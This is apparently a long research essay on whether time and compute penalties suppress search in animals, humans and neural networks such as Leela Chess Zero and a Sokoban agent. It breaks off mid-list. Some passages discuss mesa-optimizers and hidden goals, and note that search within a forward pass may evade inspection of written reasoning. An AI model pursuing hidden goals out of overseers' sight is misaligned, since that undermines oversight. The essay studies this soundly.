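In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) studied when planning helps by simulating a prey animal that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety, at least 14 moves away. The predator was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved at random.

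One version of the prey planned each move with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero also uses. It simulated sequences of its own moves and the predator's replies, estimated how they would end, and chose its move based on those estimates. The researchers allowed it to simulate 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 states per move. Since the prey can move in four directions, there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible sequences of six moves and 16,384 of seven, so even the largest limit covered only about six moves ahead.

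The other version followed habits. It started with a set of routes on which the planning prey had survived, chose one, and followed it to the end without reacting to the predator. It became more likely to choose routes that kept working.

In an open grid resembling clear water, the researchers limited the prey's sight to between one and five cells. Prey that saw further survived more often and benefited more from extra planning. But at every visual range, habit did about as well as planning with 5,000 states. Nearly all the successful routes ran along the edges, so a planner had little to discover.

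The researchers then tested 200 land-like grids with different amounts of clutter, in which only obstacles blocked the view. Planning beat habit at medium levels of clutter, where open and closed areas alternated. In these grids, the best route depended on what the predator did, and prey that planned hid behind obstacles and lured the predator out of the way. Planning had no significant advantage in nearly open or very cluttered grids. When the researchers cut the prey's view to five cells or fewer in the grids with the most varied routes, planning did no better than habit had done with an unrestricted view.

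Mugan and MacIver compared the grids with real habitats by measuring how unevenly gaps are distributed. The grids that favoured planning resembled savannas, whereas planning helped little in those that resembled open seabeds or coral reefs. The researchers also tested prey that planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas and followed habits elsewhere. These prey rarely planned, but survived about as often as prey that planned all the time.

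However, the simulation does not limit thinking time, because the predator moves once per turn whether the prey has imagined one state or 5,000. Seeing further helped because the prey knew more precisely where the predator was. The result therefore supports the claim that good information makes planning more valuable, but the claim that distance gives an animal time to plan rests on the arithmetic above.

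The habits were also unusually rigid, whereas a learned heuristic can react to a predator. Mugan and MacIver chose these habits so that both kinds of prey would start with the same knowledge. With 225 cells there are only 50,625 combinations of prey and predator positions, so a network trained on one grid could memorise a good response to each, at least while the predator was in view. Planning would have a clearer advantage on grids the network had never seen. The planner also had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour, which real prey lack.

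### What a second is worth

An animal that isn't in danger can usually make a better decision by taking longer. Researchers call this the speed–accuracy trade-off. In the standard experiment, which Schuster summarises, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and reports whether more are going left or right. Monkeys make more mistakes when they have less time, and when there are four options instead of two. In one area of the brain, each option has a group of neurons that fires faster as evidence for that option builds up, and the first group to reach a threshold determines the choice. A lower threshold would give quicker answers and more errors.

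How long an animal should take depends on what else it could do with the time. Suppose a bird chooses between two bushes, one with 10 berries and one with none. Each second of looking gives a clue that is right 60% of the time, and the bird follows the majority of its clues. If it needs $T$ seconds to travel and eat between choices, looks for $t$ seconds, and chooses correctly with probability $A(t)$, its average intake is

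$$R = \frac{10\,A(t)}{T + t}$$

Intake is highest when another second of looking adds exactly $R$ berries to the expected harvest. The bird gives up $R$ berries for each second it looks, because that is how many it would gather on average if it moved on.

| Time between choices ($T$) | Best looking time | Chance of the right bush | Price of a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1 s | 60% | 0.55 berries |
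| 30 s | 3 s | 65% | 0.20 berries |
| 100 s | 17 s | 80% | 0.07 berries |

The bird's eyes and brain are the same in every row. When choices come often, the bird loses so much by waiting a second that it should act on a single clue. When they are rare, it should look for 17 seconds. Opportunity cost thus reduces deliberation most where food is plentiful, and a bird that is hungry because opportunities are scarce can lose less by thinking for another second.

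A deadline would affect the same bird differently. If a hawk were certain to arrive after nine seconds, and the bird had nothing else to do, it should keep looking until it had just enough time left to escape. But animals rarely know when an attack will come. If there is a 1% chance of an attack in each second, every further second of looking reduces what the bird can expect from the rest of its life by 1%, so an uncertain deadline acts like a penalty on each second.

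### A fast decision that stays accurate

Archerfish seem to escape the trade-off. They knock insects off overhanging twigs with a jet of water, then have to reach the insects before halfbeaks do. Halfbeaks also feed at the surface and outnumber archerfish by at least ten to one. An insect that drops from 30 centimetres hits the water in about a quarter of a second. According to Schuster, an archerfish can begin its response as little as 40 milliseconds after the insect starts to move. It bends into the same C shape as an escaping fish, which turns it to within about 6 degrees of the landing point and gives it the right speed to arrive with the insect. In tests in the wild, archerfish got about 98% of the falling food.

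Slower archerfish decisions are no more accurate than fast ones, and adding another variable to the task did not make the fish slower or less accurate. Yet the response depends on the falling insect's horizontal and vertical speed, direction and height, and on the fish's position and orientation. Schuster considers whether the fish stores every successful response in a table. If each of the four properties of the fall took only 20 values, the table would need 160,000 entries for each position and orientation of the fish. He thinks it would be much more efficient to store the rule that connects the variables, which for small prey is just the law of free fall.

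It isn't known how the fish's neurons do this. But a stored rule would explain why the response is both fast and accurate, since the fish could apply it after only a brief look at the fall. A stored rule is a form of pre-computation, and this example suggests that a tight deadline can favour an elaborate heuristic over a crude one. The rule works because all falling insects obey the same physics. The movements of a predator that changes course in response to its prey are much harder to capture in such a rule.

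### A hundred steps

An animal's reaction time also limits how many computing steps it can perform in a row. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to combine its inputs, fire and pass the signal on. At 5 milliseconds per step, a half-second judgement, such as recognising a friend across the street, allows about 100 successive steps. Cognitive scientists call this the hundred-step rule. The archerfish's 40 milliseconds allow about eight steps, some of which its eyes use.

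The rule limits serial depth, so it most restricts a search that evaluates options one after another. If evaluating an option took 20 steps, an animal could evaluate one option in 0.1 seconds, five in half a second and 100 in ten seconds. It could evaluate more in parallel if it had enough neurons.

A transformer has a similar limit within each forward pass, which for Llama 2 70B is 320 successive matrix multiplications, and it gets another 320 with every token. Suppose it writes 50 tokens per second, so that each token takes 20 milliseconds:

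| Time available | Successive neural steps | Tokens | Successive matrix multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 20 | 5 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 s | 100 | 25 | 8,000 |
| 10 s | 2,000 | 500 | 160,000 |

A step in a brain isn't equivalent to a matrix multiplication, so the columns can't be used to compare how much each system thinks in the same time. They show that a deadline that leaves an animal only a reflex may leave a model a fair number of consecutive steps. But the five tokens a model could write in 0.1 seconds are hardly enough to name two options, let alone compare them, so any search in that time would have to happen mostly inside the layers.

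### Where the analogy holds

Most of the delay that users of a language model notice comes from hardware and engineering. The same model, with the same parameters, answers faster on better chips or when the provider groups fewer users' requests together. A fish can't replace its neurons with faster ones, so natural selection had to shorten the circuit. Training by gradient descent puts no similar pressure on a network to shorten its reasoning unless the developer sets a limit or a penalty.

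A limit on tokens resembles a deadline. If a model can write at most 2,000 tokens, a correct answer that needs 1,900 gets full credit, but one that needs 2,100 gets none. Training should therefore favour whatever reasoning works best within the limit, including search if it fits.

A penalty per token resembles an opportunity cost, but the bird's opportunity cost per second depends on how rich its surroundings are, while a developer usually sets the same penalty for a whole class of problems. Effort settings are a little closer to the bird's case because they let the penalty differ between requests.

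A token limit can also act as a penalty for continuing, as an uncertain deadline does. If the developer cuts the model off at a random point between 0 and 10,000 tokens without telling it where, each further token reduces its chance of finishing by one in 10,000. For a model that is sure of its answer, this has the same effect as the penalty of 0.0001 points per token in the earlier example. So for an animal or a model, knowing the limit in advance matters about as much as its size.

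The analogy is weakest for problems that don't change while a model reasons about them, such as mathematical questions. A predator keeps moving while its prey thinks, so the prey's plan goes out of date. A model that steers a vehicle faces the same difficulty. A chatbot's situation is closer to Mugan and MacIver's turn-based game than to a real chase, because the predator in the game waits while the prey computes.

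### How much warning does the environment give?

Whether a deadline prevents an animal from planning depends on how much warning it gets relative to the time it needs to compare options. With a few milliseconds, a fish relies on a reflex. With a few hundredths of a second, it can take in more information but probably still follows a heuristic. With ten seconds, it could compare options if its brain were capable of it.

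Warning alone doesn't lead animals to plan, though. Many reptiles live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence of planning in reptiles than in mammals and birds. Mugan and MacIver suggest that reptiles may lack the necessary brain size, or the faster neural computation that comes with a warm body. In some cases, good sight may be enough for planning even in murky surroundings. Cephalopods such as octopuses live in water, see far more sharply than most other invertebrates, and are among the invertebrates with the best evidence of planning.

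Animals can also plan before a deadline begins. While it is safe, an animal that moves into a new territory can work out routes that avoid a predator's den, and with practice these routes become habits that it can follow at once. The deadline then affects only when the animal plans. Mugan and MacIver think planning probably first evolved for stable situations like this one, before any animal used it during a chase. People face the same time limits and plan under them with varying success.

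For a language model, the nearest equivalent of that safe period is training, when a long search can produce an answer that the model later gives immediately. A strict token limit during use might therefore make the model search less when it answers, but the answer may still depend on search done in training. Earlier search can help in this way only with problems similar to those the model has already encountered.

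## Does human planning show that search survives cost pressure?

People plan although thinking takes time and energy, and they often do it for ends that have little to do with having children. Those who expect neural networks to search despite speed pressure can point to this as a precedent. Their argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection shaped the human brain while computation cost food and time.
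2. People search, which means that they compare several possible plans and choose one.
3. They choose by criteria such as comfort, friendship or curiosity, which differ from reproductive success.
4. Therefore a base optimizer that penalises computation can still produce a mesa-optimizer.

If the premises hold, human planning refutes only the claim that cost pressure always eliminates search. Hubinger and colleagues made a weaker claim, hypothesising that a time penalty would disfavour mesa-optimizers. They also conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. This does cover all cases, but the brain doesn't refute it, since nobody supposes that the brain is the smallest circuit that could do what it does.

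Human planning mainly gives reason to doubt that a developer could rely on a compute penalty to leave a network with only heuristics. How strong that reason is depends on whether people stop searching when thinking takes more effort or only search less.

### Cutting branches

Someone who makes eight choices in a row, each between two options, faces 256 possible sequences. Psychologists draw such a problem as a decision tree, in which every choice splits a branch in two. They use "pruning" to mean ignoring a branch without working out where it leads. In neural networks, the same word means removing connections.

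Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, gave 46 volunteers problems of this kind. The volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen, and each move won or lost a fixed number of points. They had to find the best sequence of two to eight moves from a random starting box, and on half the trials they had to choose the whole sequence before making the first move. The biggest gain was always 140 points, and the biggest loss was 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group.

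Huys and colleagues compared the volunteers' choices with those of several simulated players. A player that followed every sequence to its end preferred the same move as the volunteers 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best simulated player matched 91% of choices. It sometimes stopped searching a branch early, did so more often after a big loss, and favoured boxes that had paid well in the past. Even a simple planner that sometimes stopped early fitted the choices far better than a player that relied on habit alone.

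Stopping early saves a lot of work. If a planner abandons each branch with a probability of 30% at every step, it follows only about 15 of the 256 eight-move sequences to the end on average, because $256 \times 0.7^8 \approx 15$.

The volunteers' shortcut also lost them points. In the group with the 70-point loss, the best sequence could include that loss in order to reach a gain of 140. People took this route when they had only three moves to plan. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, people tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain. In the group with the 140-point loss, avoiding it lost no points, because an equally good sequence always avoided it. Yet the tendency to stop planning at a big loss was about equally strong in all three groups, and 40 of the 46 volunteers stopped more often after big losses than elsewhere. Huys and colleagues conclude that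 this pruning is a reflex that interrupts planning whether or not stopping helps.

These people searched more narrowly in the larger trees, but they still searched. The task made that outcome likely, though. Random starting boxes and changing sequence lengths made fixed habits of little use, and psychologists who study planning pick problems that require it. The experiment is evidence of how people search when they do, but much weaker evidence of how often they search in ordinary life.

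People also ignore branches that are unlikely to matter. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (2025), players steered a spaceship through three steps. At each step they chose between a move with a certain result and a move with three possible results, two of which were less likely, at 5% or 25% each. Tracing every possibility means following four outcomes per step, or 64 sequences in all. Ignoring the two less likely results leaves two outcomes per step, or 8 sequences. The study found that players ignored low-probability branches and also looked less far ahead. Older adults planned less deeply than younger ones, but there was no clear age difference in how much they ignored unlikely branches.

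The depth of planning varies with the problem too. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants got a new map for every problem and seemed to adjust how far ahead they planned from map to map. The paper argues that stored responses are an unlikely explanation, because those take long practice and no participant saw the same map twice. It doesn't claim to identify the algorithm people used.

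*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (2015) tested people who had to keep planning while they acted. They touched discs that scrolled down a screen, and from each disc they could reach only two others. Larger discs scored more. Looking four rows ahead means comparing 16 routes, and looking two rows ahead means comparing four, so someone with a fixed capacity could do the shorter calculation four times as often. The paper reports that people looked less far ahead in order to recalculate more often, or did the reverse. They looked further ahead when the task was easier.

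Psychologists have also run experiments in which each step of planning takes a set amount of time. They hide the rewards on a map of possible routes, and the player has to click on a place and wait three seconds to see the reward there. The player can stop at any time and choose a route. In these experiments, people mostly explore the route that looks best so far, and tend to stop once it is well ahead of the next best. If the large rewards lie at the far ends of the routes, they look there first. Their scores come fairly close to the best possible for the number of clicks they use.

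This is probably the nearest human parallel to a penalty per token, and people respond to it by choosing their steps carefully. But every result stays visible on the map, whereas someone planning in their head has to remember them.

Choices alone reveal little about the order in which people consider their options, so Callaway, Yu and Mattar (2024) tracked people's eyes during planning. They found a mixture of best-first search, which always extends the most promising plan so far, and Monte Carlo tree search, which Mugan and MacIver gave to their simulated prey. The eye movements also suggested that earlier accounts of pruning were too simple. Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, note that there is no agreed model of how people plan in realistic settings such as finding their way around.

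### Planning against the clock

Time pressure is the cost pressure that psychologists can vary most easily. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016), 30 people played about 400 rounds of a three-stage game. Players first chose between two pictures. Each picture had a 70% chance of leading to its usual second-stage state and a 30% chance of leading to the other one. A second choice led in the same way to one of four final states. Only one final state held a point, which moved to a different final state after about five rounds. Half the players had 2 seconds for each response and the other half had 0.7 seconds.

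The unusual transitions reveal how far ahead a person looks. Suppose the first choice leads to its usual second-stage state, and then an unusual transition leads to the point. Someone who plans to the end will want to reach the same final state again, and the other first choice now gives a better chance of that. Someone who plans only one step ahead and then relies on habit will remember that the second-stage state paid off, and will repeat the first choice. A player who relies on habit alone simply repeats whatever won last time. The three strategies give different patterns after a win:

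| Transitions in the winning round | Habit alone | One step of planning, then habit | Planning to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual, then usual | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| usual, then unusual | repeat | repeat | switch |
| unusual, then usual | repeat | switch | switch |
| unusual, then unusual | repeat | switch | repeat |

In both groups, a mixture of full and one-step planning best explained the first choices, with no contribution from pure habit. The group with less time relied more on one-step planning. At the second stage, only one step remains, so a player can either plan it or follow habit. The weight of habit at this stage was 0.37 with 2 seconds and 0.59 with 0.7 seconds.

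Time pressure thus made planning shallower and, at the second stage, replaced some of it with habit, but some planning remained even at 0.7 seconds. Each group had only 15 people, however, and because the point stayed in place for several rounds, players could have worked out their next first choice before the round began. They may therefore have had more time to think than the limit allowed.

Many game-playing programs also plan a few steps and then rely on habit, in that they simulate some moves ahead and use a learned estimate for everything after that. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) extends the idea with a model that also chooses which branches to explore, by estimating where further planning would help most.

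An earlier model explains when an animal should think at all. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, propose that an animal should deliberate about an action $a$ only when

$$\text{VPI}(a) > \bar{R}\,\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the time that deliberation takes and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward the animal earns per second, so the right side is the opportunity cost from the previous section. VPI, the value of perfect information, is the gain the animal expects from learning the action's true value.

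For example, suppose a bird knows that one bush yields 10 berries, and its experience suggests that another yields either 14 or 2, with equal probability. The second bush averages 8, so habit favours the first. If the bird knew the second bush's true yield, it would get 14 berries half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 12, which is 2 more than habit gives. Suppose working out the true yield takes 5 seconds. If the bird normally gathers 0.3 berries per second, it gives up 1.5 berries by thinking, so thinking is worthwhile. At 0.5 berries per second it gives up 2.5, and should follow its habit.

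Now suppose that, after many more visits, the bird knows the second bush always yields between 7 and 9. Thinking can no longer change its choice, so more thinking has no value, and even the smallest penalty per second is enough to make the bird stop deliberating.

Keramati and colleagues tested the rule in simulations against known findings about animals. Rats in a T-shaped maze often pause at the junction and look back and forth between the arms, as if weighing them up, but do so much less after long training. In other experiments, researchers train an animal to work for a food and then make the food unattractive, for instance by letting it eat its fill. After moderate training the animal adjusts its behaviour, but after extensive training it carries on as before. The rule reproduces this change. However, it assumes that deliberation reveals an action's true value, which rarely happens outside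 simple experiments.

Practice therefore seems to remove search more thoroughly than time pressure does. If the same were true of neural networks, a network trained for long on one kind of problem would solve it with heuristics and search only on unfamiliar problems. But this would require some pressure to save computation, which a fixed forward pass doesn't provide.

### What one planning species can show

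The experiments support the claim that people search and keep doing so when it gets harder. This may not tell us what to expect from neural networks, because a single species shows that search can survive cost pressure but gives little idea of how often it does.

Human planning is also a biased example, because only a species that plans would be likely to ask whether search survives cost pressure. We would observe human planning whether search survived in half of all evolutionary lineages or in one in a million. The observation therefore rules out a frequency of zero, but it can't help us decide between those two frequencies.

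Evidence from other animals partly answers this objection, since people could ask the question whether or not birds and octopuses planned. If those animals plan, search has probably evolved more than once, so it is less likely to be a fluke. Rats are less helpful because they may have inherited the beginnings of planning from ancestors they share with us. The evidence for planning is also thinner in octopuses than in mammals. All these animals have slow neurons and bodies to feed, so even several biological cases don't tell us much about systems with different constraints.

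The bias also affects only the fact that people plan. People would still be here to ask the question if time pressure made them give up planning altogether, or if they pruned only when it helped. The laboratory results could have come out differently, so they provide information that the existence of a planning species does not.

### Which pressure did search survive?

Humans faced description-length pressure as well as speed pressure, so people may plan because their genome is small. But genome size can't explain the difference in planning in the laboratory experiments, because the players with 0.7 seconds and the players with 2 seconds had the same kind of genome. Only the time limit differed between the conditions, so it must be the cause, apart from chance differences between two small groups.

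The objection about energy is harder to answer. Hard thinking raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, so scarce food can't have discouraged deliberation much, and the fact that deliberation survived is weak evidence that search survives cost pressure. Defenders of the argument can reply that deliberation also took time, which an animal could have spent eating or escaping. Longer deliberation did have this disadvantage, but nobody has measured how large it was for our ancestors, so nobody can match it to a training penalty of a given size.

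The experiments are also limited because the participants could already plan. They show how time pressure affects the use of an existing ability, whereas gradient descent under a compute penalty may have to build the ability while the penalty applies. In the extended model of search, when even the first bit of search took effort to build, a moderate penalty that otherwise only halved search reduced it to zero. A penalty that barely affects a skilled planner could therefore stop a network from learning to plan.

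If a developer starts to penalize tokens after a model already reasons well, the situation resembles the laboratory experiments on humans, and we can reasonably expect the model's search to become shorter and more selective. Those experiments offer little guidance about a penalty that applies from the first day of training.

### A few candidates and a lot of culture

One can also accept that people search but doubt, as Vendrov does, that comparing a few dozen possibilities contributes much to the result. A reader of *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* suggested that a network might learn many heuristics and use them to search efficiently. Vendrov agreed that this could happen but wouldn't call the result very search-like. He gave the example of a network that takes five steps of gradient descent in a billion-dimensional space before it acts. He argued that whatever process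 set up the starting point has done nearly all the optimisation.

In chess, for example, a player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, so the next four moves, two by each side, can go about 810,000 ways. Identifying the best of these takes about 20 bits of information. A player who finds it by comparing 32 lines of play gets 5 of those bits from the comparison. The other 15 come from the experience that narrowed the options to those 32 lines.

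By this measure, the player is mostly using heuristics, but an efficient searcher with limited compute would also compare few candidates. In *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2022) calculated that a planner with limited capacity should generally sample few options at each level of a very large decision tree so that it can look far ahead. With five options at each step and a limit of 30 evaluations, a planner that evaluates every option gets only two steps ahead. If it evaluates two options at each step and follows the better one, it gets 15 steps ahead. So a short list of candidates doesn't show that search has become unimportant.

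The last 5 bits can matter disproportionately for alignment, because the criterion for comparing plans determines which candidate is chosen. The harm a bad criterion can do depends on which candidates the heuristics propose. If all 32 lines are ordinary moves, even the worst choice is an ordinary move. A system whose heuristics propose 32 effective ways to achieve its goal is more dangerous, even if it compares no more candidates.

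Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from a system's choices. In the pruning experiments, the volunteers who did not consider what came after a big loss looked as if they cared far more about losses than gains. Huys and colleagues found that the volunteers disliked losses only about 1.4 times as much as they liked equal gains, and that this did not explain the pruning. An observer who ignored pruning would therefore have misjudged what the volunteers wanted. When a penalty on computation makes a searcher rely on such shortcuts, its behaviour may become a worse guide to its goals.

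Vendrov's appeal to culture weakens the claim that search made humans powerful. It leaves the four-step argument mostly intact, because that argument requires only that people use search to pursue their own goals. Rats also pause at junctions, which suggests that some search doesn't depend on human culture.

Culture could still matter in another way, because some adult planning may depend on techniques people learn from others, such as making lists, drawing maps and studying chess openings. If so, teaching partly explains human planning, and natural selection under cost pressure produced only the simpler abilities that teaching builds on. Planning experiments can't separate the two influences because their participants are adults from modern societies.

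### Written reasoning or a single pass?

A language model could search while writing out its reasoning over many tokens, or inside a single forward pass. Human deliberation resembles each in some respects.

| Feature of human deliberation | Reasoning written over many tokens | One forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Taking longer allows more steps | Yes, each token adds a pass | No, the number of layers is fixed |
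| The same circuits work repeatedly | Yes, every pass uses the same parameters | Normally no, each layer has its own |
| Thinking harder adds little energy | No, compute grows with each token | Yes, it adds none |
| Others can't see the steps | No, a developer can read the text | Yes, unless researchers analyse the network's internals |
| The thinker can stop early | Yes | No |

Each step of deliberation takes time, as does each token a model writes. The volunteers who weighed eight-move sequences seem to have followed one branch after another, kept partial results in mind and stopped when they chose. A model that writes out its reasoning can keep its partial results in the text.

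If human planning is best compared to a model's written reasoning, the human experiments suggest that a modest penalty per token would make that reasoning shorter and more selective. They don't show whether a model also searches within each forward pass. This makes the argument less relevant to concerns about hidden goals, because people can inspect at least part of a written search, though the text may leave out some of what the network computes.

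Human planning resembles a single pass in its energy use and in having steps that nobody else can observe. Serial depth doesn't rule out the comparison. At 5 milliseconds per neural step, the players with 0.7 seconds had time for about 140 successive steps, fewer than the 320 successive matrix multiplications in one pass of Llama 2 70B. The two kinds of step aren't equivalent, but some form of one-step planning might fit into a pass.

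This match undermines the argument in a different way. Human search persisted under time pressure, and the corresponding constraint inside a forward pass is a fixed number of layers. People have no such hard limit, because they can nearly always think for another second if they accept the delay. Human planning therefore gives some reason to expect search in written reasoning when longer reasoning is penalized, but very little reason to expect it inside a forward pass.

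Another difference affecting both matches is that people turn repeated plans into habits, so the same person may deliberate about a route in the first week and follow it without thinking in the tenth. A language model normally reasons from scratch each time it is given the same problem, unless it has a record of its earlier answer or its developer trains it further. Whether a person's years of practice count as training or as use depends on which of the rival comparisons from the earlier section one accepts. If they count as training, a trained network is better compared to a skilled adult, who searches much less on familiar problems.

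Human planning could also influence language models directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system trained on tasks involving people may have to reason about how people pursue goals, and could then reuse that machinery for its own optimisation. They add that this may happen even when the task doesn't mention people, if people produced the training data. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people weighing one option against another. A model might learn to compare options from these examples, even if nothing about its compute budget favoured search. In that case, if a language model kept planning under a token penalty, we would learn little about the penalty's own effect. Networks that learn mazes or games without human examples allow a cleaner test.

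## What happens to search in artificial networks when computation is limited or priced?

Game-playing networks learn little or nothing from human descriptions of planning, so if one of them searches, it probably learned to do so by solving the game. Researchers can also change a network's internal activity and see whether its chosen move changes. Most of this work uses chess and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls onto marked squares. These networks do a fixed amount of computation in each pass. Other experiments penalise each extra step or token, or the activity and length of a network's connections.

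### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network's policy output scores the legal moves, and its value output predicts the result of the game. The tree search uses both to explore future positions. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*) studied the policy output alone, without the tree search. The network is a transformer that has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate representation of each of the 64 squares. It reaches a rating above 2,600 on Lichess using one forward pass per position.

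The researchers wanted positions that simple rules would get wrong. They took 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move, discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, and kept those that the stronger version solved. The remaining 22,500 puzzles have solutions at least three moves long: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. If the network works out the third move before choosing the first, its activity should encode the third move, and disturbing that activity should worsen its choice of first move.

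To test this, they made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that altered the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weak one's. They then ran the strong network on the original board, but replaced its activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the altered board. Doing this in layer 10 at the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13% would. At the most sensitive of the other squares, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

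A second experiment changed a single attention entry. Transformers use attention to pass information between squares, and one entry often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that entry, one of about 1.5 million, to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier given the network's activity correctly identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on an untrained network.

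Jenner and colleagues call this behaviour look-ahead. They reserve "search" for comparing several lines of play, which they did not test for. Later studies found signs of such comparison. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, although its look-ahead varies a lot from position to position.

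Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split the activity of a newer Leela network into separate features, such as one that marks the squares an opponent's rook defends. They traced which features raised the probability of each move. The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7% on average. Where the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.6%, and disabling features behind one move had little effect on the features behind the other.

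So Leela seems to assess its leading moves in parallel and play the one with the highest score. This meets the narrow definition of search, but only weakly, because a network can score a move without working out what would follow it. The design of Leela's output also encourages it to assess moves separately, since it calculates each move's score from the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Still, a limit on serial depth should favour parallel assessment.

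The look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network had the winning move at some intermediate layer and then played a different one. The three tests by Jenner and colleagues gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. But the last layers had learned to favour safe moves, and this preference overrode the result of the deeper calculation in the same pass. The lost solutions involved a sacrifice in 87% of cases. When the researchers steered the network's activity away from the preference, it recovered 71.7% of them.

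Heuristics and search coexist in Leela, although Vendrov saw them as competitors. The network can do the look-ahead computation without benefiting from it. Sandmann and colleagues also provide a crude measure of how much serial depth improves Leela's play. Leela would have a rating of 1,082 if it stopped four layers before the end, compared with 2,268 with all 15 layers. A network trained with 11 layers from the start would probably do much better than 1,082, because training would fit its calculation into the layers available.

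### Chess without explicit search

Leela's policy output learns to predict which moves a tree search would examine most often, so search has shaped its training data. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the same idea on a larger scale in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They had Stockfish 16, an engine that searches, evaluate 15.3 billion moves in positions from 10 million human games. At 50 milliseconds per move, this would take about 8,864 days without parallel processing. They trained transformers to predict the evaluations, a form of pre-computation.

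Ruoss and colleagues say their players use no explicit search, because they never simulate sequences of future moves. But the players run the network once for each legal move, about 30 in an average position, and play the move with the highest predicted value. Strictly speaking, this is a search one move deep, guided by a very good learned heuristic.

The table compares their players with others in the same tournament. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

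| Player | How it chooses | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | scores each legal move | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | scores each legal move | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy output only | one pass | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with tree search | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, the source of the training data | searches for 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

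The largest transformer reached grandmaster level in fast games against people on Lichess. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since nearly every new game contains positions that haven't appeared in any earlier game. But it was rated 412 points below the engine that supplied its training data, so it would score about 9% of the points in a match against that engine.

These ratings allow a rough check on whether extra compute is more useful for heuristics or for search. The largest transformer uses 30 times as much compute as the smallest and is rated 274 points higher, a gain of about 56 points per doubling. Leela's tree search multiplies its compute by roughly 400 and adds 566 points, or about 65 per doubling. The gains per doubling are close, and the comparison mixes networks with different training, so it can't show which use is better. But it gives little support to the idea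 that a chess program should use all its extra compute for heuristics. The strongest chess engines also still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, on a scale that isn't comparable with the ratings in the table.

### Planning in Sokoban

The Sokoban agents learn by model-free reinforcement learning, not by imitating a search engine. They try actions and adjust their parameters according to the reward, without a built-in simulator of the game. The best-studied agent uses a 2019 design by Arthur Guez and colleagues. Its network has about 1.3 million parameters and three main layers. The agent runs the network three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence, and carries its internal state over from one move to the next.

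The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it loses 0.1 points per step. Its training set has 900,000 levels, each with four boxes. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. This definition is slightly broader than search, because an agent could meet it by improving a single plan. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square. These directions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the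 routes became more accurate as the network kept computing. In some levels, the agent replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one that worked.

They also tested whether the plans caused the behaviour. In 200 levels with a short route and a long one, they altered the network's last layer to represent the agent as taking the long route. The agent then took it 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random alterations of the same size. In 200 similar levels where the choice was how to push a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

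It took longer to establish whether this counts as search. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) defined search more strictly, as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and picking the best. They could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance, and the agent often changed its moves when they altered the plan. But they couldn't find anywhere that the network stored a value for each plan, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search.

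The follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, shows how the network builds its plans:

1. Parts of the network's state mark each square with the direction in which a box should leave it. The first marks appear next to the boxes and the targets.
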